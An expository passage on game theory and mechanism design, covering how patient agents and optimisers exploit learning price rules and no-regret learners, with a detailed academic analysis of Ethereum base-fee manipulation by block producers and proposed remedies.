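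The last row also corresponds to a problem from the Kelly mechanism. B has a logarithmic utility, so as a price-taker it spends 4 per round at any price. A fully patient A therefore faces the same choice as a single-round bidder against a fixed bid of 4. The price stays well above the single-round equilibrium price of 0.49 because only A is holding back. Whenever all the other agents have logarithmic utilities, a fully patient agent discounts the value of its next unit by its share of the resource, as a Kelly bidder does.

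*Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort, 2013) gives an example with different utilities that fits the same formula. Two players share one unit of a resource, and a player with a share z has a cost of (z − 1)². The operator runs the update rule until it settles and only then charges each player for its share at the final price. If both players respond honestly, each gets half at a price of 1, for a net cost of 3/4. If one player instead asks for 1/3 in every round, the price settles at 2/3 and that player's net cost falls to 2/3.

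The players pay nothing until the end, so low requests in the early rounds cost the manipulator nothing, and it is in the same position as a fully patient agent. Here R is 1/2. At a share of 1/3, the manipulator's next unit is worth 4/3, which is 2/3 above the price, and x/R is also 2/3. A constant request of 1/3 is therefore best for the manipulator. The honest player's net cost falls from 0.75 to 0.56, again a larger gain than the manipulator's.

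### Slower prices and patient agents

At γ = 0.9, cutting the step size η from 0.02 to 0.002 removes most of the manipulation. A's use rises from 4.96 to 5.77 units, and nearly all of the lost utility returns. Manipulation sacrifices utility now for a lower price later, and a smaller step size delays that gain. Suppose A starts at the myopic optimum and drops straight to 4.51 units, losing 0.22 in the first round. Without discounting, the gains from the lower price offset all of A's losses by the fifth round when η = 0.02, but take nearly 40 rounds to do so when η = 0.002. At γ = 0.9, a gain 40 rounds away counts for less than 2% of its value.

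More patience cancels this protection. The condition depends on the step size and the discount factor almost entirely through the ratio η/(1 − γ). Here 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of rounds an agent looks ahead, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If an agent looks ten times as far ahead and the rule has one-tenth the step size, the damage stays about the same, as the third and fourth rows of the table show.

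The discount factor applies per round, however long the round lasts. If rounds last a minute, an agent that looks one day ahead has a γ of about 0.9993, which puts it close to the last row at either step size. An operator that updates its price often should therefore expect agents with ordinary planning horizons to act as if they were almost fully patient.

A smaller step size η has a drawback, because the price needs more overuse to rise by the same amount. In the earlier example, the climb from 0.5 to 1 took 25 units of overuse at η = 0.02, but it takes 250 at η = 0.002. The same arithmetic applies to a manipulator pushing the price down. To bring it from 1 to 0.729, total use must fall short of capacity by about 14 units at the larger step size and 135 at the smaller one, and that capacity goes unused.

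Delay is another way to slow a price. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider a principal, such as a seller, who learns how to act from an agent's responses. A third party withholds each response from the principal for D rounds. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent then has no reason to sacrifice more than γ^D/(1 − γ) in any round:

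| Delay D | Largest worthwhile sacrifice at γ = 0.9 | Largest worthwhile sacrifice at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 rounds | 0.05 | no effective limit |
| 100 rounds | 0.0003 | no effective limit |
| 1,000 rounds | practically zero | 0.004 |

Their guarantee also disappears as γ approaches 1. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) proves that if a seller learns a buyer's value from its purchases and the buyer doesn't discount, the seller's worst-case revenue loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds under any pricing algorithm. The seller in that paper wants revenue and the operator here wants efficiency, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly, but in both settings slow learning fails to prevent manipulation by sufficiently patient participants.

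### What a learner must observe and remember

Haghtalab et al. and Amin et al. assume that the agent knows the price-setter's algorithm and computes its best reply. A learner has to discover the strategy from experience, but it can do so without knowing η, B's utility or even that B exists. It needs to observe the current price and its own use and payoff, and to connect its use in one round with the price in the next.

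Q-learning makes this connection if the price is part of the situation the agent remembers. After using x units at price λ, the agent moves its estimate for that choice towards

current payoff + γ × (best estimated payoff from the new price onwards)

The agent learns to assign higher values to lower prices because it earns more at them. Using less lowers the price, so the agent's estimate of the value of using less comes to include part of that higher value. Dai and colleagues let each of their Q-learning agents observe the price λ, its own current value for the resource, and how much of the game had passed, and they set γ to 0.9. But under the standard primal-dual methods, the agents paid nothing and could gain from a false report immediately as well as through later prices, so their misreporting under those methods doesn't show how much they had learned about moving λ.

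If the agent's memory leaves out the price, the second term is the same for every choice, and the agent ranks its options by current payoff alone. It may still find the strategy by accident if it keeps to each level of use for long stretches and compares their average payoffs. Starting from a price of 1, five rounds at 4.51 units average a higher payoff than five rounds at 6 when η is 0.02. When η is 0.002, the stretches have to last nearly 40 rounds.

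Noise makes this strategy harder to discover. At η = 0.002, holding back one unit lowers the next price by 0.002 and saves A about 0.012 in the next round. If B's needs vary by a unit or two from round to round, they move the price at least as much, so A must try each level of use many times to detect the effect of its own choices. A small step size probably delays discovery even for a patient learner, although the strategy is still worth 1.00 per round once found.

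A myopic learner, which considers only the current round's payoff, never learns to hold back, however long it plays. The agents of Ben Mazziane and colleagues were also myopic, but they learned to manipulate the price because, under the Kelly mechanism, their bids moved it in the same round. With a posted price, A's use affects the price only one round later, so the same method doesn't lead A to manipulate it. Since λ is already fixed, A's payoff of 6 ln x − λx rises with its use x as long as 6/x exceeds λ, and gradient descent leads A to 6/λ, the demand of a price-taker.

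Minimizing regret, as usually defined, also leads a learner to buy more. At the fully patient outcome the price is 0.729, and at that price the best fixed choice in hindsight would be 8.23 units, worth 6.65 per round after payment. A earns 5.75, so its measured regret stays at about 0.89 per round. A no-regret learner would buy more to remove that regret, which would raise the price back to 1 and reduce its payoff to 4.75.

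Amin and colleagues mention an alternative called policy regret, proposed by Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari, which accounts for how the other side may react to the learner's choices. If A compares each fixed level of use at the price it would eventually produce, 4.51 units is best. The price-taker at 6 units then has a long-run regret of 1.00 per round, and the manipulator has none.

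## Why a learning price-setter can be exploited

The update rule is itself a learning algorithm. Suppose the price-setter's payoff each round is the price times the excess, λ × (total use − capacity). The slope of this payoff with respect to λ is the excess. A price-setter that takes a step up the slope each round, and never lets λ go below zero, follows the update rule. This is the online gradient descent that bidders used in the repeated Kelly mechanism, called gradient ascent when the learner maximises a payoff. It is a no-regret algorithm if the price has an upper limit and the step size suits the number of rounds.

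Theorists have studied what a player can gain by knowing that its opponent uses such an algorithm. They call the player with this knowledge the optimiser and its opponent the learner. Here the price-setter is the learner, and the optimiser is an agent that uses the resource.

### What an optimiser can earn by committing

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares the optimiser's earnings with the Stackelberg value of the game. This is the most the optimiser can earn in a single round if it first announces its strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, and the learner then picks its best reply. The Stackelberg value is at least as high as the optimiser's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, and often higher.

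Under mild conditions, an optimiser can earn almost its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner by repeating its Stackelberg strategy until the learner finds the best reply. The fully patient agent A of the previous section does this when it holds its use at 4.51 units and lets the price settle, so its payoff of 5.75 is a Stackelberg value.

### Playing one way, then another

Against some learners, an optimiser can earn more than the Stackelberg value. A mean-based learner totals what each action would have earned over all past rounds, and almost always plays an action whose total is at or near the highest. Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm that shifts probability towards actions with higher totals, is mean-based.

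In the example that Deng and colleagues give, the optimiser picks a row and the learner picks a column. Each cell shows the optimiser's payoff and then the learner's, with 0.01 standing for a small positive number:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser's Stackelberg value is 0. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner replies with Mid and the optimiser gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average, whichever column the learner plays.

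Now let the game last 1,000 rounds. The optimiser plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner always pick the column with the highest total and break ties in the optimiser's favour:

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Right |
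| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | (game over) |

Mid is the best reply to Bottom throughout the second half, but its total is so low after 500 bad rounds that it recovers only at the very end. The optimiser earns 2 in each of the last 495 rounds, an average of 0.99 per round over the whole game. Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan earns close to 1 per round against any mean-based learner if the game is long enough.

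The learner finishes with a total payoff of 0, and no single column would have earned more. By the usual definition it has no regret, although it played the wrong reply for nearly half the game.

### Swap regret

Swap regret is a stricter measure that detects this mistake. For each action, the learner's gain is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single replacement in every round where it played that action. Swap regret is the sum of these gains. In the example, replacing Right with Mid in the last 495 rounds would have earned 495 more, so the learner's swap regret is 495 while its ordinary regret is zero.

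If a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the optimiser's average payoff can't stay above the Stackelberg value. We can show this by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the optimiser played some mix of Top and Bottom. Low swap regret means that Right was close to the best reply to that mix, so the optimiser earned roughly what it would have earned by committing to the mix, which is at most the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to the rounds where the learner played Left or Mid.

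*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes how a learner with low swap regret escapes exploitation in this game. When the learner switches to Right, it starts a fresh record of the rounds in which it plays Right, and Mid almost immediately looks better than Right in that record. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build such a learner by running a separate no-regret algorithm for each action.

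The protection can be slow to take effect. Hartline gives a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which one of the learner's two actions is only slightly better than the other. If the difference is 0.01, a learner with an average swap regret of 0.005 can still let the optimiser earn 0.5 per round.

Low swap regret is also necessary to protect a learner in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an algorithm can incur a swap regret of R, there is a game in which an optimiser earns R/2 more than the Stackelberg value over the whole game. A learner with only two actions gets this protection from ordinary no-regret learning. It can replace every action with the first, replace every action with the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the other two gains, so swap regret is small if those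 two gains are small.

### Private information and unknown payoffs

Mansour and colleagues also study Bayesian games, in which the learner has private information, called its type, that varies from round to round. An operator would be in this position if it saw each round's capacity before the agents did. Running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each type doesn't protect the learner. It must also have little to gain from swapping one complete plan, which names an action for every type, for another. Mansour and colleagues call the measure of this gain polytope swap regret and prove that keeping it low is enough to protect the learner. Their algorithm becomes impractical with many types, because three actions and ten types already give 59,049 plans.

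Most of this work assumes that the optimiser knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, drop that assumption and find that no strategy guarantees the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever the optimiser does, some no-regret learner keeps it well below the Stackelberg value in one of them. The optimiser can succeed if it knows enough about how the learner updates. For example, if the learner has two actions and always moves towards the better reply to the optimiser's last move, the optimiser can find the learner's switching point by binary search.

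An agent can learn even more from a constraint price. If it knows that η is 0.02 and sees the price rise from 0.5 to 0.7, it can work out that total use exceeded capacity by 10 units. Even without knowing η, it can tell from the direction of the change whether use was above or below capacity.

An optimiser can also probe a gradient-descent learner relatively quickly. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) compares how long an optimiser needs to discover its Stackelberg strategy by testing a learner's replies. The number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of tests against gradient descent, but can grow exponentially against a mean-based learner, because the optimiser has to outweigh an ever longer record before each new test. An optimiser can therefore work out a learner's payoffs sooner when the learner reacts quickly to recent play.

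An operator could also design its algorithm around the opponents it expects. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) gives an efficient way to compute the best no-regret algorithm when the learner knows which payoffs its opponent might have and how likely each is. The paper also cites earlier work showing that multiplicative weights is Pareto-dominated in some games, meaning that another algorithm does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. These results cover a single opponent and a finite list of actions.

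### Sellers who learn prices from patient buyers

A seller who learns what to charge faces a similar danger. Suppose a buyer values a good at 0.8 per round but accepts only prices below 0.1. A no-regret seller learns to charge just under 0.1. Its regret is low because any higher fixed price would have sold nothing, yet it earns about 0.7 less per round than it would if the buyer paid full value. Policy regret, which explained why holding back was best for A, doesn't capture this loss. The buyer applies the same cut-off whatever the seller did before, so policy regret equals ordinary regret.

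Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret as the gap between the revenue from posting the best fixed price to a truthful buyer and the revenue from a buyer who knows the seller's algorithm and exploits it as well as possible. A truthful buyer accepts whenever the price is below its value.

Fast learning can increase the loss. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) considers a seller who uses binary search between 0 and 1 to find the buyer's value. If a buyer with a value of 1 refuses the first offer of 0.5, the seller never offers a higher price.

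Amin and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds for every pricing algorithm. Let T be the number of rounds and define the buyer's horizon as

T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)

For some distribution of buyer values between 0 and 1, strategic regret is at least T_γ/12. Over 10,000 rounds, that gives the following minimum losses:

| Discount factor γ | Buyer's horizon | Minimum worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
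| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 833 |

The proof turns the repeated game into a one-round auction. The buyer reports a value, which determines the sequence of prices and purchases that a buyer with that value would have produced. The auction then picks one round of that sequence at random, with earlier rounds more likely. The buyer has no reason to lie, because the sequence for its true value is the best it can achieve. But in a one-round auction, a seller who doesn't know the buyer's value must lose a fixed fraction of the maximum revenue for at least one possible value. The seller can't remove that loss by learning over many rounds if the buyer doesn't discount future rounds.

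The seller's average loss can therefore shrink to zero only if T_γ grows more slowly than T, so the buyer must be less patient than the seller. Amin and colleagues defend this assumption for online advertising, where an advertiser wants to reach people who have just viewed its product and gains almost nothing from reaching them much later. Algorithms that achieve low strategic regret all exploit this impatience. The one by Mohri and Muñoz Medina repeats each refused price for several rounds, so a buyer who lies has to wait for the benefit. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes a seller who first learns from prices drawn at random, which the buyer can't influence. The guarantee on this seller's loss becomes worthless as γ approaches 1.

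### Which results apply to a constraint price

Which results carry over to a shared constraint depends on how many of the agents are strategic and on what they pay.

Suppose A and B pay for their own use but act together as a single optimiser. All payoffs are linear in the price, so with an upper limit of 5, a price of 1 is equivalent to charging 5 a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise. The price-setter therefore has, in effect, two actions. The theorem about learners with two actions applies, provided the price has a high enough upper limit and the step size suits the number of rounds, so the pair can't earn more than its Stackelberg value.

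But this ceiling is very high. If the pair commits to using 10 units, the price-setter has no reason to charge anything, so the Stackelberg value is the full 16.30 of utility, compared with 6.30 after payment at a price of 1. The pair can reach it by staying slightly below capacity until the price hits zero. At η = 0.02, bringing the price down from 1 to zero takes a total of 50 units of unused capacity. The theorem shows that the pair can't profit from exceeding the limit on average, but it doesn't rule out driving the price to zero.

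The group penalty gives a better result if all agents share one reward, as a team of robots might. The price-setter earns what the team loses in penalties, and the price affects nothing else, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Deng and colleagues prove that in such a game an optimiser can't do better than the equilibrium value against a no-regret learner. The equilibrium value here is 16.30, which an honest team already earns at the right price, so the team gains nothing by manipulating the price. The proof doesn't extend to agents with separate utilities, who can each leave the sacrifices to the others.

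When A is strategic and B is a price-taker, no theorem about matrix games applies directly, because B reacts to the price within the round. The example still allows a direct calculation. In the long run, and for a small step size, the update rule fixes two averages:

A's average use = 10 − average of 4/λ

A's average payment = 10 × (average of λ) − 4

The price would drift without limit if the first equation failed. The second equation comes from squaring both sides of the update rule and summing over all rounds, which leaves an error that shrinks with η. If A makes the price fluctuate around some average, A's average payment is the same as at a steady price, but the average of 4/λ rises, so B takes more and A gets less. Alternating between high and low use therefore can't beat the best steady strategy, and 5.75 is the most a patient A can earn.

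*Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument with the roles reversed. The learner is a bidder in repeated first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, and the optimiser is the seller. The paper proves that low ordinary regret doesn't protect the bidder but low linearised regret does. Linearised regret is calculated by replacing each round's payoff curve with its tangent at the learner's choice. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) extends the protection to several bidders and to auction rules that change every round. These theorems limit a seller's revenue, so they are only an analogy for a price-setter that wants to limit agents' gains.

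The work on bidders also suggests a precaution. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, found that gradient ascent protects a bidder if it enforces the limits on the bidder's choices after every step. A "lazy" version keeps an unrestricted running total and enforces the limits only when it acts, which makes it mean-based and exploitable. For a constraint price, the difference matters when the price reaches zero. Suppose total use stays one unit below capacity for 100 rounds while the price is zero. Under the standard rule, which keeps the price from going below zero after every round, the first unit of overuse raises the price. Under a lazy rule with η = 0.02, the running total has fallen to −2, and the agents can exceed capacity by 100 units in total before the price rises above zero. The two versions are identical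 as long as the price stays above zero, so the standard rule doesn't stop A from holding back.

The lower bound on strategic regret is also only an analogy and doesn't rule out better payment rules, because an operator that wants efficiency can give up revenue to make agents honest. If it charged each agent for the harm its use does to others, as in the corrected airline bill, no agent, however patient, would have a reason to misstate its needs. Under the standard rule, a patient A that takes 4.51 units at a price of 0.729 looks exactly like an honest agent with a utility of about 3.29 ln x.

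None of these theorems predicts the outcome when there are several separate strategic agents. The Stackelberg value assumes a single leader to whom everyone else reacts. If A and B each hold back, expecting the other to respond as a price-taker, both are mistaken.

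## Ethereum's base fee: manipulating a deployed price rule

Ethereum, a blockchain that processes payments and runs programs, has used a constraint price since August 2021. The shared resource is computation, measured in gas. Roughly every 12 seconds, one block producer publishes a block, which is a batch of users' transactions. A lottery picks the producer, with odds proportional to the ether (Ethereum's currency) each has put up as a stake. The pricing formula, the price and the size of every block are public, so a strategic agent doesn't have to infer them.

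The agents in earlier sections paid the price themselves. A block producer doesn't pay it, but decides how much gas each block uses, which determines how the price changes next.

### How the fee moves

Every transaction pays a base fee per unit of gas. If a block has base fee b and uses s units of gas, and the target size is s*, the next block's base fee is

b × [1 + φ · (s − s*)/s*]

The rule works like the earlier one, but it changes the price by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. The step φ is 1/8 and a block may hold up to twice the target, so a full block raises the fee by 12.5% and an empty block lowers it by the same percentage. After one full and one empty block, the fee is 63/64, or 98.4%, of its old value.

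The Ethereum Foundation's *protocol priorities update 2026* (2026) puts the maximum block size at 60 million gas, twice its earlier level, so the target is now 30 million. The Ethereum Foundation says a test network is due to try a maximum of 200 million on 15 December 2026. Larger blocks raise the sums at stake, but the thresholds below depend only on φ and how tips compare with the base fee.

The protocol burns, or destroys, the base fee, and the producer keeps only a tip. Each user sets a tip and a cap on the total. Suppose the base fee is 100 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas. A user with a tip of 4 and a cap of 200 pays 104, and the producer gets 4. A user with a tip of 10 and a cap of 105 pays 105, and the producer gets only 5 because the cap limits the tip.

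### Why a myopic producer plays honestly

*Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (Roughgarden, 2020) proves that a myopic producer does best by following the protocol. The base fee b depends only on earlier blocks, so the producer can't change it for its own block. Let μ be the producer's cost of including one unit of gas. Each transaction with a tip above μ adds to its profit. A fake transaction costs it b + μ per unit of gas, because the protocol burns the base fee on fakes too. The most profitable block therefore contains every real transaction that covers the base fee and the cost, up to the size limit, and no fakes.

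Users also have an obvious best bid, which is to set the cap at what the transaction is worth to them and the tip at μ. It stops being the best bid only when demand jumps so fast that even a double-sized block can't fit the transactions of everyone willing to pay. Users then have to outbid each other with tips until the base fee catches up.

The scheme depends on burning the base fee. If the producer received the fee, it could privately refund part of it to users, and the posted price would no longer be binding. Roughgarden proves that, with the burn, a producer and its users can't raise their joint profit within one block through any private deal.

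These guarantees don't cover threats by the block producer. Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2025), in *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, describe a producer who announces that it will exclude anyone who doesn't pay it an extra $5. The producer gains if even one user gives in. Roughgarden's theorem doesn't apply here because it takes the users' bids as given.

The guarantees also cover only a single block. For longer periods, Roughgarden considers a producer that controls every block. It could publish empty blocks until the base fee was close to zero and then keep blocks at the target size permanently, collecting as tips what users would have paid in base fees. With φ = 1/8, seven minutes of empty blocks (35 blocks) would cut the fee by 99%.

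Roughgarden expects a cartel of many producers to have trouble doing the same. On its turn, a member earns the most by filling its block to twice the target at the low fee, which pushes the fee back up. It free-rides on the other members, who gave up tips to lower the fee. A cartel also can't hide what it is doing by padding its blocks with fake transactions, because these count toward the block's usage and pay the base fee, which is burned.

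### Profiting from one empty block

A producer may not need a cartel or a majority. Azouvi, Goren and colleagues (2023), in *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism*, analyse a producer X who wins each block with probability p. Demand is steady, and at the ordinary base fee it fills blocks exactly to the target. Suppose that fee is 100 gwei and the ordinary tip ε is 4. The attack goes as follows:

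1. X wins a block after someone else's and publishes an empty one. It earns no tips, and the base fee falls to 87.5.
2. If X also wins the next block, it fills it to the target and no further, so the fee stays at 87.5. Users who used to pay 104 in total now pay 102, and X receives 14.5 instead of 4.
3. X continues in this way until another producer wins a block, fills it completely and brings the fee back to about 100.

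Users' share of the gain in step 2 is 2 gwei, which is half the ordinary tip. Azouvi and colleagues call this fraction α, so α is 0.5 here. With a target of 30 million gas, X earns 0.12 ether from an honest block, nothing from the empty block and 0.435 ether from each block at the lowered fee.

To find out when this pays, compare X's expected earnings over one run of consecutive blocks. Once X has a block, the run lasts 1/(1 − p) blocks on average, so honest play earns

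s*ε / (1 − p)

Under the attack the first block earns nothing. With probability p there is a second block, and from then on the expected number of blocks is again 1/(1 − p), each at the higher rate:

p · s*(φb + (1 − α)ε) / (1 − p)

The attack earns more if

p > ε / (φb + (1 − α)ε)

In the example the threshold is 4/14.5, or about 28%. A producer with 30% of the stake would expect 0.186 ether per run instead of 0.171, a gain of 9%. The trade resembles the earlier one in which A used less now to pay a lower price later. The probability p reduces the value of the later gain, much as the discount factor did for A, because X benefits from the lower fee only if it wins the next block.

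The threshold depends heavily on how large the tip is relative to the base fee. With α = 0.5:

| Tip as a share of the base fee | Threshold at φ = 1/8 | Threshold at φ = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% |
| 4% | 28% | 48% |
| 10% | 57% | 89% |

The attack is therefore most attractive when the base fee is high and tips are low. Azouvi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that one entity held more than 30% of the stake.

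Several of their assumptions work against the attacker, including that transactions that miss the empty block don't pile up and raise later demand, and that X publishes only one empty block per run. Azouvi and colleagues report that Jens Hougaard and Mohsen Pourpouneh also found the attack profitable for a minority, but in a model where producers know the distribution of demand and can create congestion by delaying transactions.

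Another assumption that greatly helps the attacker is that users notice the lower fee and offer most of the difference to X as a tip. If their wallets kept offering tips of 4 gwei, X would earn 4 gwei on later blocks and would have lost the tips from the empty one. X has some leverage, because more transactions qualify at a base fee of 87.5 than a target-sized block can hold, and X can pick those with the highest tips. But users have only seconds to react. Azouvi and colleagues acknowledge that users would need to track what producers do, and that sophisticated users would push naive ones to the back of the queue.

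### Joining without communication

Azouvi and colleagues find that another producer with a large enough share would rather not undo the attack by filling its blocks, contrary to what Roughgarden's argument about cartels implies. Suppose a producer Y wins the block after X has lowered the fee. If Y fills its block to twice the target, it collects extra tips but pushes the fee back up. If it stops at the target, it gives up those tips, but the fee is still low if Y wins the next block or wins another one after X.

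The choice depends on what the extra transactions would pay. Let Δ be the extra tip income from a full block, as a fraction of the income from a target-sized one. It is 0 if the extra users will pay only the base fee and 1 if they will pay as much as everyone else. In the running example, Y does better by joining if its share exceeds the following threshold:

| Δ | Share above which Y joins |
|---|---|
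| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1 | 58% |

X and Y don't have to communicate, because Y only has to see that the fee is low and expect X to keep it there. Small producers still gain by filling their blocks, so Roughgarden's point holds for them. But they may not stop the attack if most blocks come from a few large producers.

Y might also publish an empty block of its own, expecting X to help keep the fee down afterwards. Y needs a larger share to do this. When X has 30% and Δ is 0.2, Y needs about 27%, hardly less than the 28% it would need to attack alone. X's presence therefore makes it much easier to join an attack than to start one. These figures are for producers who calculate their best strategy, and Azouvi and colleagues don't test whether learning agents would behave the same way.

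### Paying a producer to publish nothing

A user can start the attack too. Suppose a user has transactions that need g units of gas and pays the current producer slightly more than s*ε, the tips from an honest block, to publish an empty one. The next base fee is lower by φb, so the user saves gφb. The bribe pays for itself if

g/s* > ε/(φb)

In the example this is 4/12.5, or 32% of a target-sized block. That is 9.6 million gas, enough for about 457 simple transfers. The bribe costs about 0.12 ether, which a group of users could split.

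The bribe repays the producer's loss at once, so even a myopic producer would accept it, whatever its share of the stake. This is consistent with Roughgarden's theorem on private deals, which covers deals about one block, because the user here pays in one block to save in the next. The user needs other users to keep offering the ordinary tip. If they raised their tips to compete for the cheaper block, the user would have to outbid them and could lose the saving.

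### Knowing the next blocks in advance

The 28% threshold applies if X doesn't know whether it will win the next block. Under Ethereum's current lottery, producers learn their own slots 32 to 62 blocks ahead, according to Azouvi and colleagues. X can therefore wait to attack until it knows it has at least two blocks in a row, so it no longer risks losing the next block after it attacks.

With two blocks in a row, honest play earns two ordinary tips per unit of gas, while the attack earns φb + (1 − α)ε once. The attack earns more if the tip is below φ/(1 + α) of the base fee, or 8.3% in the example. X's share doesn't change this threshold, only how often the opportunity comes up. A producer with 1% of the stake gets a given pair of neighbouring blocks with probability 1 in 10,000, or about five times a week at 7,200 blocks a day.

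Longer runs make it worthwhile to publish more than one empty block. In the example, and if users keep paying 102 in total, X earns the following amounts in ether:

| Blocks in a row | Honest play | One empty block first | Two empty blocks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.31 | 1.53 |

Azouvi and colleagues leave the best strategy as an open problem.

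Producers can also influence the lottery. Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, note that even small producers can bias Ethereum's randomness source, RANDAO, and slightly raise their expected number of blocks without risk. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) gives a method for calculating the value of this bias when consecutive blocks earn more together than separately. In one of its illustrative models, a run of k blocks earns k√k, so four in a row are worth 2.8 times as much as two. In the table above, the best attack on four blocks earns 3.5 times as much as the best attack on two. Manipulating the fee would therefore give producers another reason to manipulate the lottery.

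### Slowing or smoothing the fee

The simplest remedy is a smaller step. At φ = 1/16, an empty block lowers the fee by only 6.25%, and the threshold in the example rises from 28% to 48%. But the fee takes about twice as long to catch up when demand rises. If every block is full, the fee doubles in 6 blocks at φ = 1/8 and in 12 at φ = 1/16. Until it catches up, users may have to compete through tips, which is the problem the base fee was meant to solve.

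Even when nobody manipulates the base fee, the current step size can keep it from settling. Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*, prove that under steady demand the fee ends up within a fraction φ of its equilibrium, between 87.5 and 112.5 if the equilibrium is 100. It may never settle within that range if many users value their transactions almost equally, because a small change in the fee then prices nearly all of them in or out. In one example, 3,000 transactions worth between 200 and 230 each arrive per block, but a block holds only 1,000, and blocks keep switching between full and empty.

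A smaller step makes this less likely. Leonardos and colleagues give a formula for the largest step that guarantees convergence in the simple case where values are spread evenly around the equilibrium and total demand equals one full block. By that formula, φ = 1/8 is safe if values range at least 7% either side of the equilibrium, and φ = 1/16 is safe if they range at least 3.3%. But for any positive φ, some distribution of values makes the fee chaotic. During such swings an honest producer may have no paying transactions to include, so an empty block isn't proof of manipulation.

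Another idea is to keep φ at 1/8 but apply it to the average size of the last few blocks. With a two-block average, an empty block lowers the fee from 100 to 93.75 instead of 87.5. But if an honest producer then fills its block completely, the average of the two blocks is exactly the target and the fee stays at 93.75 for one more block, so X gets two chances at half the discount. Azouvi and colleagues conclude that this makes the attack worse, though they simulate only the current rule and their own remedy. Under the assumptions of those simulations, the threshold in the running example is about 31%, slightly above the current 28%, so a two-block average seems nearly useless rather than harmful.

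Their own remedy is a geometric average, which gives recent blocks more weight:

new average = (1 − q) × latest block size + q × old average

With q = 1/2, an empty block again lowers the fee to 93.75. A full block then raises it to 96.7, because the average gives the full block more weight than the earlier empty one. In simulations with 10,000 runs per setting, Azouvi and colleagues found that the attack was profitable in far fewer cases with geometric averaging.

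The rules compare as follows in the running example. The thresholds for the two averages assume that honest producers fill their blocks completely and that X uses whatever discount remains when it next wins a block.

| Rule | Threshold for X | Full blocks needed to double the fee | Full blocks needed for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule, φ = 1/8 | 28% | 6 | 20 |
| Smaller step, φ = 1/16 | 48% | 12 | 38 |
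| Two-block average, φ = 1/8 | 31% | 7 | 21 |
| Geometric average, q = 1/2, φ = 1/8 | 37% | 7 | 21 |

Geometric averaging gives about half the protection of the smaller step and delays the fee by only one block. It is weaker against producers who know their slots. With two blocks in a row, X would earn 0.248 ether instead of 0.24, a gain that hardly justifies the manipulation. With three, it would earn 0.58 instead of 0.36, because the average still contains the empty block and the fee keeps falling while X publishes target-sized blocks.

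Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, proposed a different deterrent to collusion. Half of the base fees would go into a pool, and the producer of each new block would receive 1/8192 of the pool, so producers would benefit from a high fee. Azouvi and colleagues show that this barely affects a lone attacker. The attacker's empty block shrinks the pool, but other producers bear nearly all of that loss.

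### Evidence from the live network

No documented case of this attack on the live network is known. The closest evidence concerns multi-block strategies in general. Most producers sell the right to assemble their blocks to specialised builders, in an auction held just before each block is due. Builders compete for MEV (maximal extractable value), the profit available from choosing and ordering transactions. Jensen, von Wachter and Ross (2023), in *WIP*, reported preliminary and inconclusive signs that builders bid extra to win several blocks in a row.

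A larger analysis, *Does multi-block MEV exist?* (Stichler, 2025), found no sign of deliberate multi-block strategies in about 4.3 million slots from September 2022 to May 2024. Runs of blocks by the same builder were rarer than in a simulation that assigned slots at random according to each builder's daily market share. Average payments to producers rose from about 0.05 ether for single blocks to 0.08 for runs of nine. But within a run, builders paid only slightly more for later blocks, whereas a builder who had made a sacrifice early on should have bid much more to secure the payoff.

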